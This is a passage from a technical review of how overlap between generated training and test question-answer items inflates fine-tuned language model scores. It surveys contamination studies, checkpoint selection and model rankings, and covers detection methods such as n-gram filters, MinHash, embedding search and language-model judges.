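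One of the questions about a withheld event shows how this could happen. The question was who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only the last is a person. The model ranked "tie" first before training and "Thomas Bright" first afterwards. It could have switched just by learning that questions beginning with "who" have names as answers.

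The procedure that produced the wrong options happened to put "Western and Eastern" in about a third of all the questions. The model switched from this option to the correct one in 26% of its newly correct answers about trained events and 30% of those about withheld events. Excluding those cases, it still learned to answer 21% of the questions it had initially got wrong about trained events and 19% of those about withheld events.

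Subtracting one gain from the other attributes half a point to facts and the remaining 12.9 to style, which may understate the contribution of facts. If the model can already reject the three bad options, knowing the event as well adds nothing to its score, so the subtraction may miss facts that it did learn. The withheld events may also not be entirely separate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that documents about different events share more content than they intended, in which case some of the gain on withheld events could come from facts. They compared the names and words in the two groups of newly correct questions and found no unusual similarity, but this would not catch subtler links. They conclude that the improvement came from some combination of the two kinds of learning.

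The test format probably matters here. Training on other articles helped little, if at all, in the fill-in-the-blank test by Pulici and colleagues. A blank offers fewer clues about its answer than four options do. Their adapters and training data also differed from those in *FICTIONALQA*, so the format is a likely but unproven explanation for the contrast.

The event split shows that training can still raise the score on generated questions when the training and test documents are separate. The model may, for example, learn the generator's style. That skill is a real ability if the developer's claim is about questions from the same generator, but some of it may be useless for questions from mechanics.

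### Familiarity with the task

Familiarity with the test task can also raise scores on public benchmarks, even when the training and test questions share no facts. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same amount of pretraining computation.

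The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models had no significant advantage on either test. Fine-tuning only the older models produced a gap much like the original one.

The newer models might still have led because they had memorised test questions, so the researchers changed the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did about equally well when the researchers scored each model on the answer text it gave the highest probability. The newer models moved ahead when the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options. If the newer models had only memorised the answers, changing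 the format should have mattered much less.

More recently, Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. They compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned, which scored 27 points higher on average. They then gave every model a short course of reinforcement learning, first on one question with its answer and then on the benchmark's own questions without answers. On the questions without answers, the models were rewarded for the answer they gave most often. After this training, the gap almost vanished. Training on the benchmark's questions could itself have inflated the scores, but the results were nearly the same when the team trained on half of one benchmark and tested on the other half. One family of fine-tuned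 models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead, so fine-tuning can add more than familiarity with the task.

Training data can also resemble a test in more than format. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues found that generated data similar to a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test set, even if it contains none of the benchmark's questions. When they rewrote GSM8K's problems with new settings but the same solution steps, models trained on the similar data did substantially worse.

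None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on a company's documents, but they show why the usual comparison between a fine-tuned model and the original exaggerates how much the model learned from the documents: only the fine-tuned model was trained on the task. A fairer baseline is the original model fine-tuned on similar items from unrelated documents, as in the comparison by Pulici and colleagues.

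### Choosing when to stop training

Developers usually save several copies of a model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is held out from training for such decisions. If the validation questions overlap with the training questions, this selection favours checkpoints that have memorised more.

Suppose again that 31% of the items overlap. An early checkpoint answers 60% of those correctly and 50% of the others, for a score of 53.1%. After several more passes through the data, the model answers 90% of the overlapping items but only 45% of the others, and its score rises to 59.0%. The team keeps the later checkpoint, which is 5 points worse on new material. With this much overlap, a gain of 2.3 points on the overlapping items more than offsets a one-point loss on the rest.

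In *FICTIONALQA*, the error on held-out documents first fell and then rose, while the error on the training documents kept falling as the model memorised them. A rise in validation error is the usual signal to stop training. Validation items that restate training items would delay this signal, because the error on them keeps falling.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) argues that overlap biases developers towards models and training settings that overfit. Lee and colleagues pretrained models on C4, a large collection of web text, with and without its duplicated text. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model trained on the full collection did best on validation texts that had a near-duplicate in it, but the models trained without near-duplicates did best on texts from two other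 collections. A developer who tested only on the duplicated texts would therefore have picked a model that did worse on the other collections.

In that experiment, the duplicates made little difference to the overall validation score, at least for the smaller models, because only 4.6% of the validation texts had a duplicate. In sets of generated items, the share can be many times higher.

A separate final test set is the normal safeguard against choosing a checkpoint badly, but it won't help if the team shuffled all the items together before splitting them. The test set will overlap with training about as much as the validation set does, so the test score will appear to confirm the choice.

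Choosing a model by its test results also raises its score, because the best result is usually partly due to chance. This would happen even if no test item resembled a training item. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) examined ordinary classifiers, such as decision trees, across 2,047 datasets. Choosing the best of ten configurations by their test results raised the measured AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.040 on average, compared with picking a configuration at random and scoring it by cross-validation. If a team reuses an overlapping test set to choose checkpoints, both the overlap and the selection raise the score.

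### Comparing models

Inflation can change how models rank because it doesn't raise every model's score by the same amount. The models in the study by Lewis and colleagues differed greatly in how much they gained from repeated questions.

On WebQuestions, RAG had the highest total score at 45.5, followed by T5 at 44.7 and DPR at 42.4. On questions without overlap, which the models could not have memorised, the order reversed, with DPR at 22.2, T5 at 22.0 and RAG at 21.1. These margins are too small to show which system was better, but RAG's 3-point overall lead over DPR came entirely from the questions with overlap.

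On Natural Questions, T5 scored 7.8 points higher than DPR on repeated questions and about 11 points lower on the others. With 32.5% of the questions repeated, DPR scored higher overall. If more than 59% had been repeated, T5 would have scored higher overall despite being much worse at answering new questions. A generated test set can reach such a share, as in the earlier example of seven questions on a five-fact passage, where it was 65%.

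Larger models may benefit most from overlap. Allamanis trained small neural networks to predict the next token of JavaScript code. A standard network's accuracy was 55.1% on a test set that included files duplicated in training and 49.1% without them. For the names that programmers choose, which are harder to predict, accuracy was 17.7% with the duplicates and 8.6% without. The gap was wider for a larger network, apparently because it memorised more of the duplicates with its extra capacity. Comparing a large adapter with a small one on overlapping items could therefore overstate the large adapter's advantage.

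Unequal familiarity with the task also changes how models rank. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned 56 models on the same task-relevant data, the models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) provides some contrary evidence from 36,000 trained model variants whose training settings were deliberately chosen by test score, which is normally a serious mistake. This inflated the scores but barely changed the rankings, as long as every model was treated the same way. Choosing settings this way gives each model a similar chance to benefit from luck, whereas overlapping items can raise the scores of models trained on identical data by very different amounts, as they did for T5 and DPR.

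## How large is the inflation where it has been measured?

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of the inflation for generated question-answer pairs. Researchers would have to fine-tune the same model twice on equal numbers of items from one generated set, once after splitting the set by item and once after splitting it by source, and compare the held-out scores. The existing figures come from logic puzzles, public benchmarks, forum questions and classifiers trained on model activations, and they range from less than one point to several tens of points.

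In the closest experiment, *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw accuracy rise more with the document split (roughly an item-level split) than with the event split (roughly a source-level split). However, the models were trained on documents rather than questions, and the training sets differed in size. Invented text always made up the same share of the training mixture, so in the same number of steps the model went through a small set more often than a large one. Shared events may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

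### Does training on a rewording help only with that question?

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. If a duplicate helps only with its own question, the score should rise only on the half whose duplicates the model was trained on.

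The model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, whose training data is public. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a worked solution for each training item, and the team used LoRA to fine-tune Olmo on the questions and solutions.

The clearest results come from 250 murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark. Each mystery is a long story that a language model wrote from a tree of facts about two suspects, and the test is to name the murderer. Researchers made three kinds of reworded mystery. For the kind closest to the original, a generator wrote a new story from the same tree. For the other two, the researchers first changed part of the tree without changing the solution. They changed one branch for one kind and all the branches about the innocent suspect for the other.

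| Training data | Trained half | Other half | TrueDetective (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same tree | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| One branch changed | 85.7% | 86.0% | 28.3% |
| All the innocent suspect's branches changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |

Accuracy rose by 20 to 22 points on mysteries with no duplicate in training, as much as on those with one. Training on reworded duplicates raised accuracy about as much as training on exact copies. The score on TrueDetective, a different set of detective stories, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

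They also point out that the control is weak. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the stories may be too hard for it to show an improvement. Another complication is that the starting score comes from a model without any of this fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned models learned from solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that solves 91.6% of the mysteries itself. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, the fine-tuned models reached only 81% to 83%, so a few points of the gain depend on which model wrote them.

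The other two benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on that half and to 43.4% on the other. Three of the four kinds of rewording removed most of this gain, leaving both halves within about two points of the starting score. The fourth, which shuffled the clues, replaced the categories and paraphrased the text, lowered both halves to about 28%. The team tentatively attributes this drop to the puzzles and their solutions having drifted too far from the originals.

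On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, training on exact copies of half the tasks helped mostly with that half. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 63.0% on the copied half and to 48.8% on the other. Training on reworded tasks raised it to 55.1% and 53.6%, respectively. The reworded tasks also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model may have learned some programming that is useful beyond MBPP. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

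Earlier contamination makes the results on both benchmarks harder to interpret. Olmo's original training data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles word for word and a semantic duplicate of every MBPP task. The model had therefore already trained on many of the items in the supposedly untrained halves, or on duplicates of them.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether similarity alone could explain the gains. They fine-tuned on items from Olmo's training data that were close to the benchmark questions, by cosine similarity, but did not duplicate them. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. MuSR accuracy barely changed, at 65.3% or 68.6% depending on which part of the data the items came from. MBPP accuracy rose to 48.8%, and ZebraLogic accuracy fell to 22.9%. The team concluded that a similar topic is not enough to explain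 the gains.

This is a weak test for MuSR because the corpus contained nothing like a murder mystery, and the closest items had a similarity of only about 0.4. The main experiment is more informative. Accuracy on the untrained half of the mysteries rose by 20 points when every training item was a different mystery of the same type. Practice on closely related puzzles therefore helped even when none of them duplicated the one in the test.

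### A smaller dose, and what removing duplicates would achieve

Those experiments trained the model only on duplicates, which exaggerates the effect duplicates would have in a large mixed dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated a more realistic proportion. They calculated that about 4 in 10,000 examples in Olmo's training data duplicate any given MBPP task, and applied that rate to MuSR.

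The researchers started with 10,000 general training examples that included no murder mysteries. In one version, they replaced 500 of these with rewordings of 125 mysteries, four for each. In another, they used four exact copies of each mystery instead. They then trained three base models on each version for ten epochs, or full passes through the data. The clean model, trained on the original examples, had the same amount of fine-tuning, so this comparison is fairer than the one with an untuned model.

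| Model | Mysteries tested | Clean training | With rewordings | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained half | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other half | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained half | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Other half | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained half | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other half | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

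When the training set included rewordings of half the test items, accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points on that half and by 10 to 11 points on the other half. Only the difference, 3 to 6 points, came from training on a rewording of the test item. Deleting every training item that duplicated a test item would therefore leave two thirds to three quarters of the gain.

The remaining gain is a fair measure of how the model would do on further MuSR mysteries, but it overstates any general improvement in reasoning about evidence. For a model trained on maintenance manuals, removing duplicates would likewise not remove any advantage that comes from practice with the generator's questions.

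When models were trained on exact copies of test items, most of the gain was specific to those items. Scores rose 23 to 32 points more on the copied half of the test than on the other half, and both Qwen models solved almost every copied mystery.

The result for Olmo is the least secure. After five epochs, its clean and reworded versions did equally well on the untrained half, whereas both Qwen models already showed a significant gap. Part of Olmo's later gap arose because its clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects.

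The dose is also only partly realistic. The estimate came from simple programming tasks, which are common in training data. In the example of the 200 manuals, a test item has on average 0.36 training items about the same fact, or about 2 in every 10,000 training items, so the dose per test item is similar to the one in this experiment. But all the training items there come from the same generator and have the same format, so the model gets far more practice with the generator's style than in this experiment, where 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries.

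### How repetition and later training change the effect

Murder mysteries test reasoning, and a model that learns the solution to one learns nothing about who committed the murder in the next. Questions about facts are closer to questions generated from a corpus. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned three models on general instructions mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They included each MMLU question one, three or five times. They also trained a clean version of each model on the same total number of examples, but without any MMLU questions.

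The team wanted to test a method for suppressing the effects of contamination, but the scores without that method are useful here. They separate rewordings of the training questions from different MMLU questions:

| Model | MMLU questions tested | Clean training | Each question once | Each question three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Rewordings | 43.4% | 60.1% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Different questions | 40.6% | 49.2% | 47.5% |
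| Qwen2.5 | Rewordings | 67.1% | 76.9% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Different questions | 67.3% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewordings | 56.5% | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Different questions | 54.9% | 66.3% | 66.9% |

When the training set contained each question once, the gain was 4 to 8 points larger on rewordings of those questions than on different questions. With three repetitions, it was 13 to 37 points larger. After five repetitions, Mistral answered 97.2% of the rewordings correctly but only 46.3% of the different questions. Repetition therefore greatly improved the model's answers to questions it had trained on but barely improved its answers to others.

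Rewording the questions did little to reduce the inflation. The models scored at most about three points lower on reworded training questions than on exact copies. This is the best available evidence of what happens when a generator writes two questions about the same fact and a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, although here people wrote the questions and the answers were multiple choice.

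The same experiment with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, gave a very different result. After the models trained once on some TruthfulQA questions, accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions rose from 26.9% to 86.5% for Mistral, from 57.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5, and from 45.2% to 88.5% for Llama. TruthfulQA questions have a common structure, and a model may learn to reject the answer that sounds familiar. MMLU covers many unrelated subjects, so practice on one question helps less with the next. Closed-book questions about torques and service intervals should be more like MMLU's.

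Chai and colleagues call training on other questions from the same benchmark "domain-level contamination". By that definition, every developer who trains on one part of a dataset and tests on another has contaminated the test. The clean models in the study had seen no questions from either benchmark, so the gains on questions that were not in the training data partly reflect learning the format.

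Later training can hide the effect of overlap without removing it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In one version, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, then fell almost to the level of the clean models as training continued.

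Kocyigit and Yildirim next trained both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, which didn't include the test questions. The gap returned after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The contaminated models led by more than 2 points in all but one case, and by as much as 4 points for the smallest model. After supervised fine-tuning, they led only on the contaminated benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning they also did somewhat better on related tests they had not seen.

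These were exact copies of test questions. The error bars also don't cover the variation between training runs, which matters for gaps of 2 points. Still, some teams continue pretraining on their documents before fine-tuning on questions, and a check between the two stages could miss an effect that appears in the final model.

### Splitting one dataset in two ways

*When the Wrong Key Wins* compares item-level and source-level splits for hallucination detectors, which are classifiers that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The comparison uses ScientistQA, where several questions are about the same scientist. Scores are given as AUROC (also called AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

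| Detector | Random split | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Llama's activations | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| Removes keywords and measures the change in Llama's preferences | 0.917 | 0.908 |

With a random split, the two detectors score almost equally well. Keeping all questions about one person on the same side of the split lowers the first detector's score by 14 points and the second's by only 1. The paper suggests that a classifier trained on activations can learn regularities specific to a person, for example that Llama is usually wrong about a particular physicist. This would help with test questions about that physicist but not about anyone else.

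These scores cover only questions for which Llama had the relevant knowledge. There were about three such questions per person, so with a random 80/20 split, about 96% of test questions would have at least one other question about the same person in the training set. On the full dataset, where Llama often lacked the facts, splitting by person lowered the activation-based detector's score from 0.808 to 0.626 and the keyword-based detector's from 0.819 to 0.794.

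The evaluation method changed along with the split, as the paper discloses. The scores for the split by person come from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, while the random-split scores come from separate held-out sets. The paper also gives two values for the activation-based detector's score under the split by person, 0.765 in a table and 0.730 in the text, so the drop could be 17 points. The table includes results for Mistral and Qwen, but according to the text, the team did not complete the audit for those models. The direction of the effect is credible, but its exact size is uncertain.

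Overlap can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a classifier trained to detect when the text in a prompt contradicts what a language model has learned. The dataset contains each example in two nearly identical versions, one with a conflict and one without. A random split of the rows gave an accuracy of 24.4% at one layer of the model, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split gave 56%. Under the random split, the classifier had apparently learned to recognise each example and then gave the test version the label of its twin in the training set.

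A generator could create the same problem by writing true-or-false items in pairs. If "The pump bolts require 24 newton metres" is in the training set as true, and "The pump bolts require 42 newton metres" is in the test set as false, a model that mainly remembers the wording will get the test item wrong.

### Large overlap with a small measured effect

ELI5 is a collection of questions and paragraph-long answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its creators used TF-IDF to find and separate similar questions, but the training and validation sets still overlapped heavily. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, took 300 validation questions and retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowd workers judged every pair, and the team checked their labels by hand. At least 81% of the validation questions had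 a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic.

This heavy overlap barely affected the answers' scores. Only 53 of the annotated questions had no paraphrase in training, too few for a precise comparison, so Krishna and colleagues also ran an automatic classifier on all 1,507 validation questions. It flagged 43.6% as overlapping. Their system, which searched Wikipedia before answering, ranked a correct article first for 17.0% of the flagged questions and 10.4% of the others. But its answers to the flagged questions scored only 0.8 points higher on F1 and 0.4 points higher on ROUGE-L, a measure of the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer.

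The classifier missed many paraphrases, so the group without flagged overlap still contained a lot of overlap, which would shrink the difference between the groups. ROUGE-L was also such a poor measure of answer quality that it could hardly have detected inflation. Copying the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two published systems. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question averaged 21.2, yet human judges preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

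Other evidence suggests that the system did rely on the overlap. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages with random ones, the system's ROUGE-L score fell by only 0.2 points. It could still explain how to shield electronics with a Faraday cage, even though its pretraining text consisted of books published before 1919. The team concluded that training questions had largely removed the need to search.

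The effect was also small in a more recent case where the measure worked well. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) is about a model that judges translations of problems into formal language. No problem identifier appeared in both the training and test sets, but 31.4% of the 950 test rows had exactly the same problem text as a training row. The paper reports a detection score of 0.961 on all test rows and 0.955 on those with new problem text, a difference of 0.006.

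There are two likely reasons. First, the model scored 0.955 on new problems, so it had little room to do better on familiar ones. If the score were a simple average, even perfect results on the overlapping rows would have raised it by only 1.4 points. Second, the repeated problem text did not reveal the answer, because the model had to judge the translation, which was new in all but 44 rows.

### What makes the inflation large or small?

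The number of items per source affects both parts of the inflation formula. With more items on the same facts, more test items have a counterpart in training, and the model trains on each fact more often. In the maintenance manuals, about 31% of test items share a fact with a training item. If training on such an item raised accuracy, beyond the gain on different questions, by as much as one exposure to an MMLU question did, the held-out score would be inflated by about 1 to 3 points. If it raised accuracy by as much as three exposures did, the inflation would be 4 to 12 points.

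These estimates could be much too low for closed-book questions about private documents. A model can often get an MMLU question right without having trained on it, but it is unlikely to guess a torque value specified in an unpublished manual. Figuerola Hurtado's adapter went from about zero to 84.2% on reworded questions about facts it had trained on. If 31% of test items had the same advantage, the inflation would be about 26 points. That figure is closer to an upper limit, because the adapter had trained on eight wordings of each claim.

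Open-book testing usually reduces the inflation. The estimated inflation for open-book FiD was about half that for closed-book BART. Some inflation remains because a model can still recall an answer from training when the search program returns the wrong passage.

Training for more epochs doesn't change how many test items overlap with the training set, but it gives the model more chances to memorise those that do. Qwen3 solved 71.9% of the exactly copied mysteries after five epochs and 99.2% after ten. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share of invented text in the training mixture from 5% to 50% or 100% in preliminary experiments, the models memorised its wording without any visible period of generalisation. Training that intensively on a small set should inflate scores on near-duplicates more than on questions that ask about the same fact in a different way.

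Larger models often gain more from overlap, but the evidence is mixed. Allamanis found a larger effect in a larger code model. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models' advantage on GSM8K with their advantage on a modified version of the same problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference between the two grew with model size. After reinforcement learning, it shrank with size because the larger models also improved on the modified problems. Their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so these trends may not hold for the much larger models that companies now fine-tune.

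## How can overlap be detected, and how can its effect be measured?

A team that generates its own training and test questions can compare the two sets. Comparing their wording takes little computation and finds copies, while comparing their meaning takes more but can also find rewordings. Measuring how much the overlap raised the score requires experiments with the model, because comparing texts cannot show this.

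If the pipeline recorded each item's source document, a search of those records can find every pair of items from the same document with almost no effort. The search doesn't show which of those items are about the same fact, or which facts recur in other documents.

### Matching words exactly

Hashing is the way to compare texts that needs the least computation. A program first normalises each question, for example by converting it to lower case and deleting spaces and punctuation. A hash function then turns the result into a short code, which is the same for identical texts and almost always different for others. Finding the codes that occur in both the training and test sets takes seconds.

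Exact matching works well where people reuse whole questions. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* describes a model fine-tuned on the US nuclear regulator's public question banks and tested on past exams. People wrote these questions, and most exam questions come straight from the banks. The team converted every question to lower case, kept only the letters and digits, and then removed the 711 of 4,289 bank questions that matched an exam question. Without this step, 573 of the 700 exam questions (82%) would have had a copy in the training set.

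Changing a single word defeats this check, so developers often look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In a survey of nine model releases up to 2025, Spiesberger and colleagues found that every filter described in any detail compared wording, and that the n-grams were 10 to 20 words long. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's paper on a family of open models, describes a filter that hashes 8-grams and states that the filter won't find paraphrased or translated test items.

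Long n-grams suit web pages better than short questions. "What torque do the mounting bolts of the coolant pump require?" has 11 words, so it contains no 13-grams. Shorter n-grams cause false alarms, because "what torque do the" could begin a question about any machine.

Two items can share a long n-gram without asking about the same fact. *MiST* (2026) describes training cybersecurity models partly on generated items. A 13-gram filter removed about 3.78% of the candidate training items, most of them generated from public catalogues of software flaws and attack methods. Their wording matched some test questions because both cited the same catalogue entries. Items that cite the same entry may ask about the same fact or only repeat the entry's official name, and an n-gram filter can't distinguish these cases.

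*IronLLM* (2026) describes a partial remedy that weights rare 5-grams more heavily than common ones. In a set of manuals, a shared part number would then count for more than a safety warning that every manual repeats. The method also combines question overlap with answer overlap, giving three quarters of the weight to the question.

### Jaccard similarity and containment

Instead of requiring one long match, a program can measure how much two texts have in common. Let A and B be the sets of distinct words, or of distinct n-grams, in two texts. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either:

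J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Containment is the share of one text's elements that also occur in the other:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Containment is the better measure when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose an open-book training prompt has 300 distinct words, including all ten distinct words of a test question. The Jaccard similarity is 10/300, or about 0.03, while the containment of the question in the prompt is 1. But a long passage may contain ten common words by chance, so for long texts n-grams are safer elements than single words.

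The table compares the torque question, as a test item, with three training questions. The near-duplicate is "What torque do the coolant pump mounting bolts require?" The paraphrase is "How tight should a technician make the bolts that hold the coolant pump in place?" The last question, which has a different answer, is "What torque do the blade guard bolts of the band saw require?"

| Measure | Near-duplicate | Paraphrase | Band saw |
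|---|---|---|---|
| Same hash | No | No | No |
| Longest shared run of words | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Jaccard similarity of words | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity of 3-grams | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Containment of the test question's words | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

On each of these measures, any threshold that flags the paraphrase would also flag the harmless band saw question. The near-duplicate stands out when the measures compare single words, but barely when they compare 3-grams, because moving one phrase changes most of the 3-grams in a short question.

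Both items about the coolant pump have the answer "24 newton metres", so hashing the answers would match them, but it would also match every other item with that answer. Also requiring the same source document is much more selective, and takes almost no extra work if the pipeline recorded the sources. This check would still miss the reversed question, "Which bolts need a torque of 24 newton metres?", and any question about the same fact generated from another manual.

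### MinHash and banding

MinHash finds pairs of texts with a high Jaccard similarity without comparing every pair, which would be too slow for a large corpus. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to each word, and the program keeps the lowest number in each text. Every word that occurs in either of the two texts is equally likely to have the lowest number. The texts have the same minimum only if that word occurs in both, so the chance of a match equals their Jaccard similarity, s.

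The program repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, which gives each text a list of 100 minimums. It then cuts each list into b bands of r numbers, called rows, and treats two texts as a candidate pair if they agree on every row of at least one band. A given band matches with probability s^r. All b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance of finding the pair is:

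P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 rows, the program finds a pair with a similarity of 0.8 more than 99.9% of the time, and a pair with a similarity of 0.5 about 47% of the time. If it compared single words, it would almost certainly find the near-duplicate of the torque question, but it would find the band saw question 47% of the time and the paraphrase only 0.6% of the time.

Changing to 50 bands of 2 rows would raise the chance of finding the paraphrase to 87%. But the program would also find nearly every question that starts with "What torque do the", and a slower method would have to filter them out.

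MinHash is faster than calculating Jaccard similarity directly, but it doesn't detect any overlap that the direct calculation would miss. Most teams with generated items don't need it. For example, the BMW team's training and test items form about 20 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare directly.

### How many rewordings do the standard filters miss?

Yang, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) that filters based on wording can miss contamination. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. Its scores on the original questions rose, but n-gram checks did not detect the contamination. Bommarito cites this result as a reason to doubt that new wording alone protects a generated test set from contamination.

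Spiesberger and colleagues later tested published filters on naturally occurring duplicates. They searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of two sets of programming problems, MBPP and the harder CodeForces, and used a language model to confirm the matches. They then reproduced several of the filters and counted how many of the confirmed pairs each would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
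|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (used for GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (used for GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (Jaccard of at least 0.8) with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. One reason is that the team's definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but could be solved by the same algorithm, and a comparison of wording could not be expected to find those pairs. The Olmo team had also filtered its data before the comparison, which may have removed some of the duplicates that were easier to find.

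Even so, the filters missed nearly word-for-word restatements, which made up another 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs. That is more than all the filters combined removed.

Filters should do better on items generated from the same document, because the generator tends to reuse the document's technical terms. Boulila and colleagues studied lightly altered Reddit posts, and the figures reported for their near-duplicate filter imply that it found about 58% of the test records that had a related record in training. That rate is probably optimistic for paraphrases, because a generator told to vary its questions will usually change more than a few words.

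### Embedding search and language-model judges

To find paraphrases, a program can compare embeddings instead of words and retrieve the training items with the highest cosine similarity to each test item. The two torque questions should have similar embeddings, because both are about how tightly to fasten the same bolts. Questions about other parts of the pump, or about bolts on other machines, may be nearly as similar.

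Spiesberger and colleagues compared cosine similarity with Jaccard similarity and the overlap of short n-grams on reworded items they had generated. In most cases, cosine similarity separated duplicates from other pairs best, but it was still far from reliable. Among naturally occurring pairs, fewer than 1% were duplicates at cosine similarities below about 0.35. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but reached only 60–85% above 0.8.

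Checking only the closest training item also misses many duplicates. For CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems. When the team checked the 100 closest texts in each of five training datasets, it found a duplicate for 75.9%.

Embedding search is therefore most useful for producing a shortlist of pairs for a language model to judge one by one. Asking the model whether two items are similar may lead it to flag the band saw question. A better question is whether someone who had learned the training answer could answer the test question without further information. Given both items with their answers, a good judge should flag the two questions about the pump but not the one about the band saw.

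Spiesberger and colleagues told their judge to count a training item as a duplicate only if it covers the test question. A training item that lists the torque of every bolt on the pump covers a test question about one bolt, but an item about one bolt does not cover a question about all of them.

The judge, a version of Google's Gemini, was checked on 190 hand-labelled pairs. It identified at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. Where the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the pairs as duplicates in any category of non-duplicates.

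Even a 5% error rate adds up over a shortlist. If the judge sees 20 candidates for every test item and makes mistakes independently, it will wrongly flag 64% of the test items that have no duplicate. The team therefore had a stronger model review every pair that the first judge had flagged. The pipeline in *IronLLM* shortlists pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and ends with human inspection instead.

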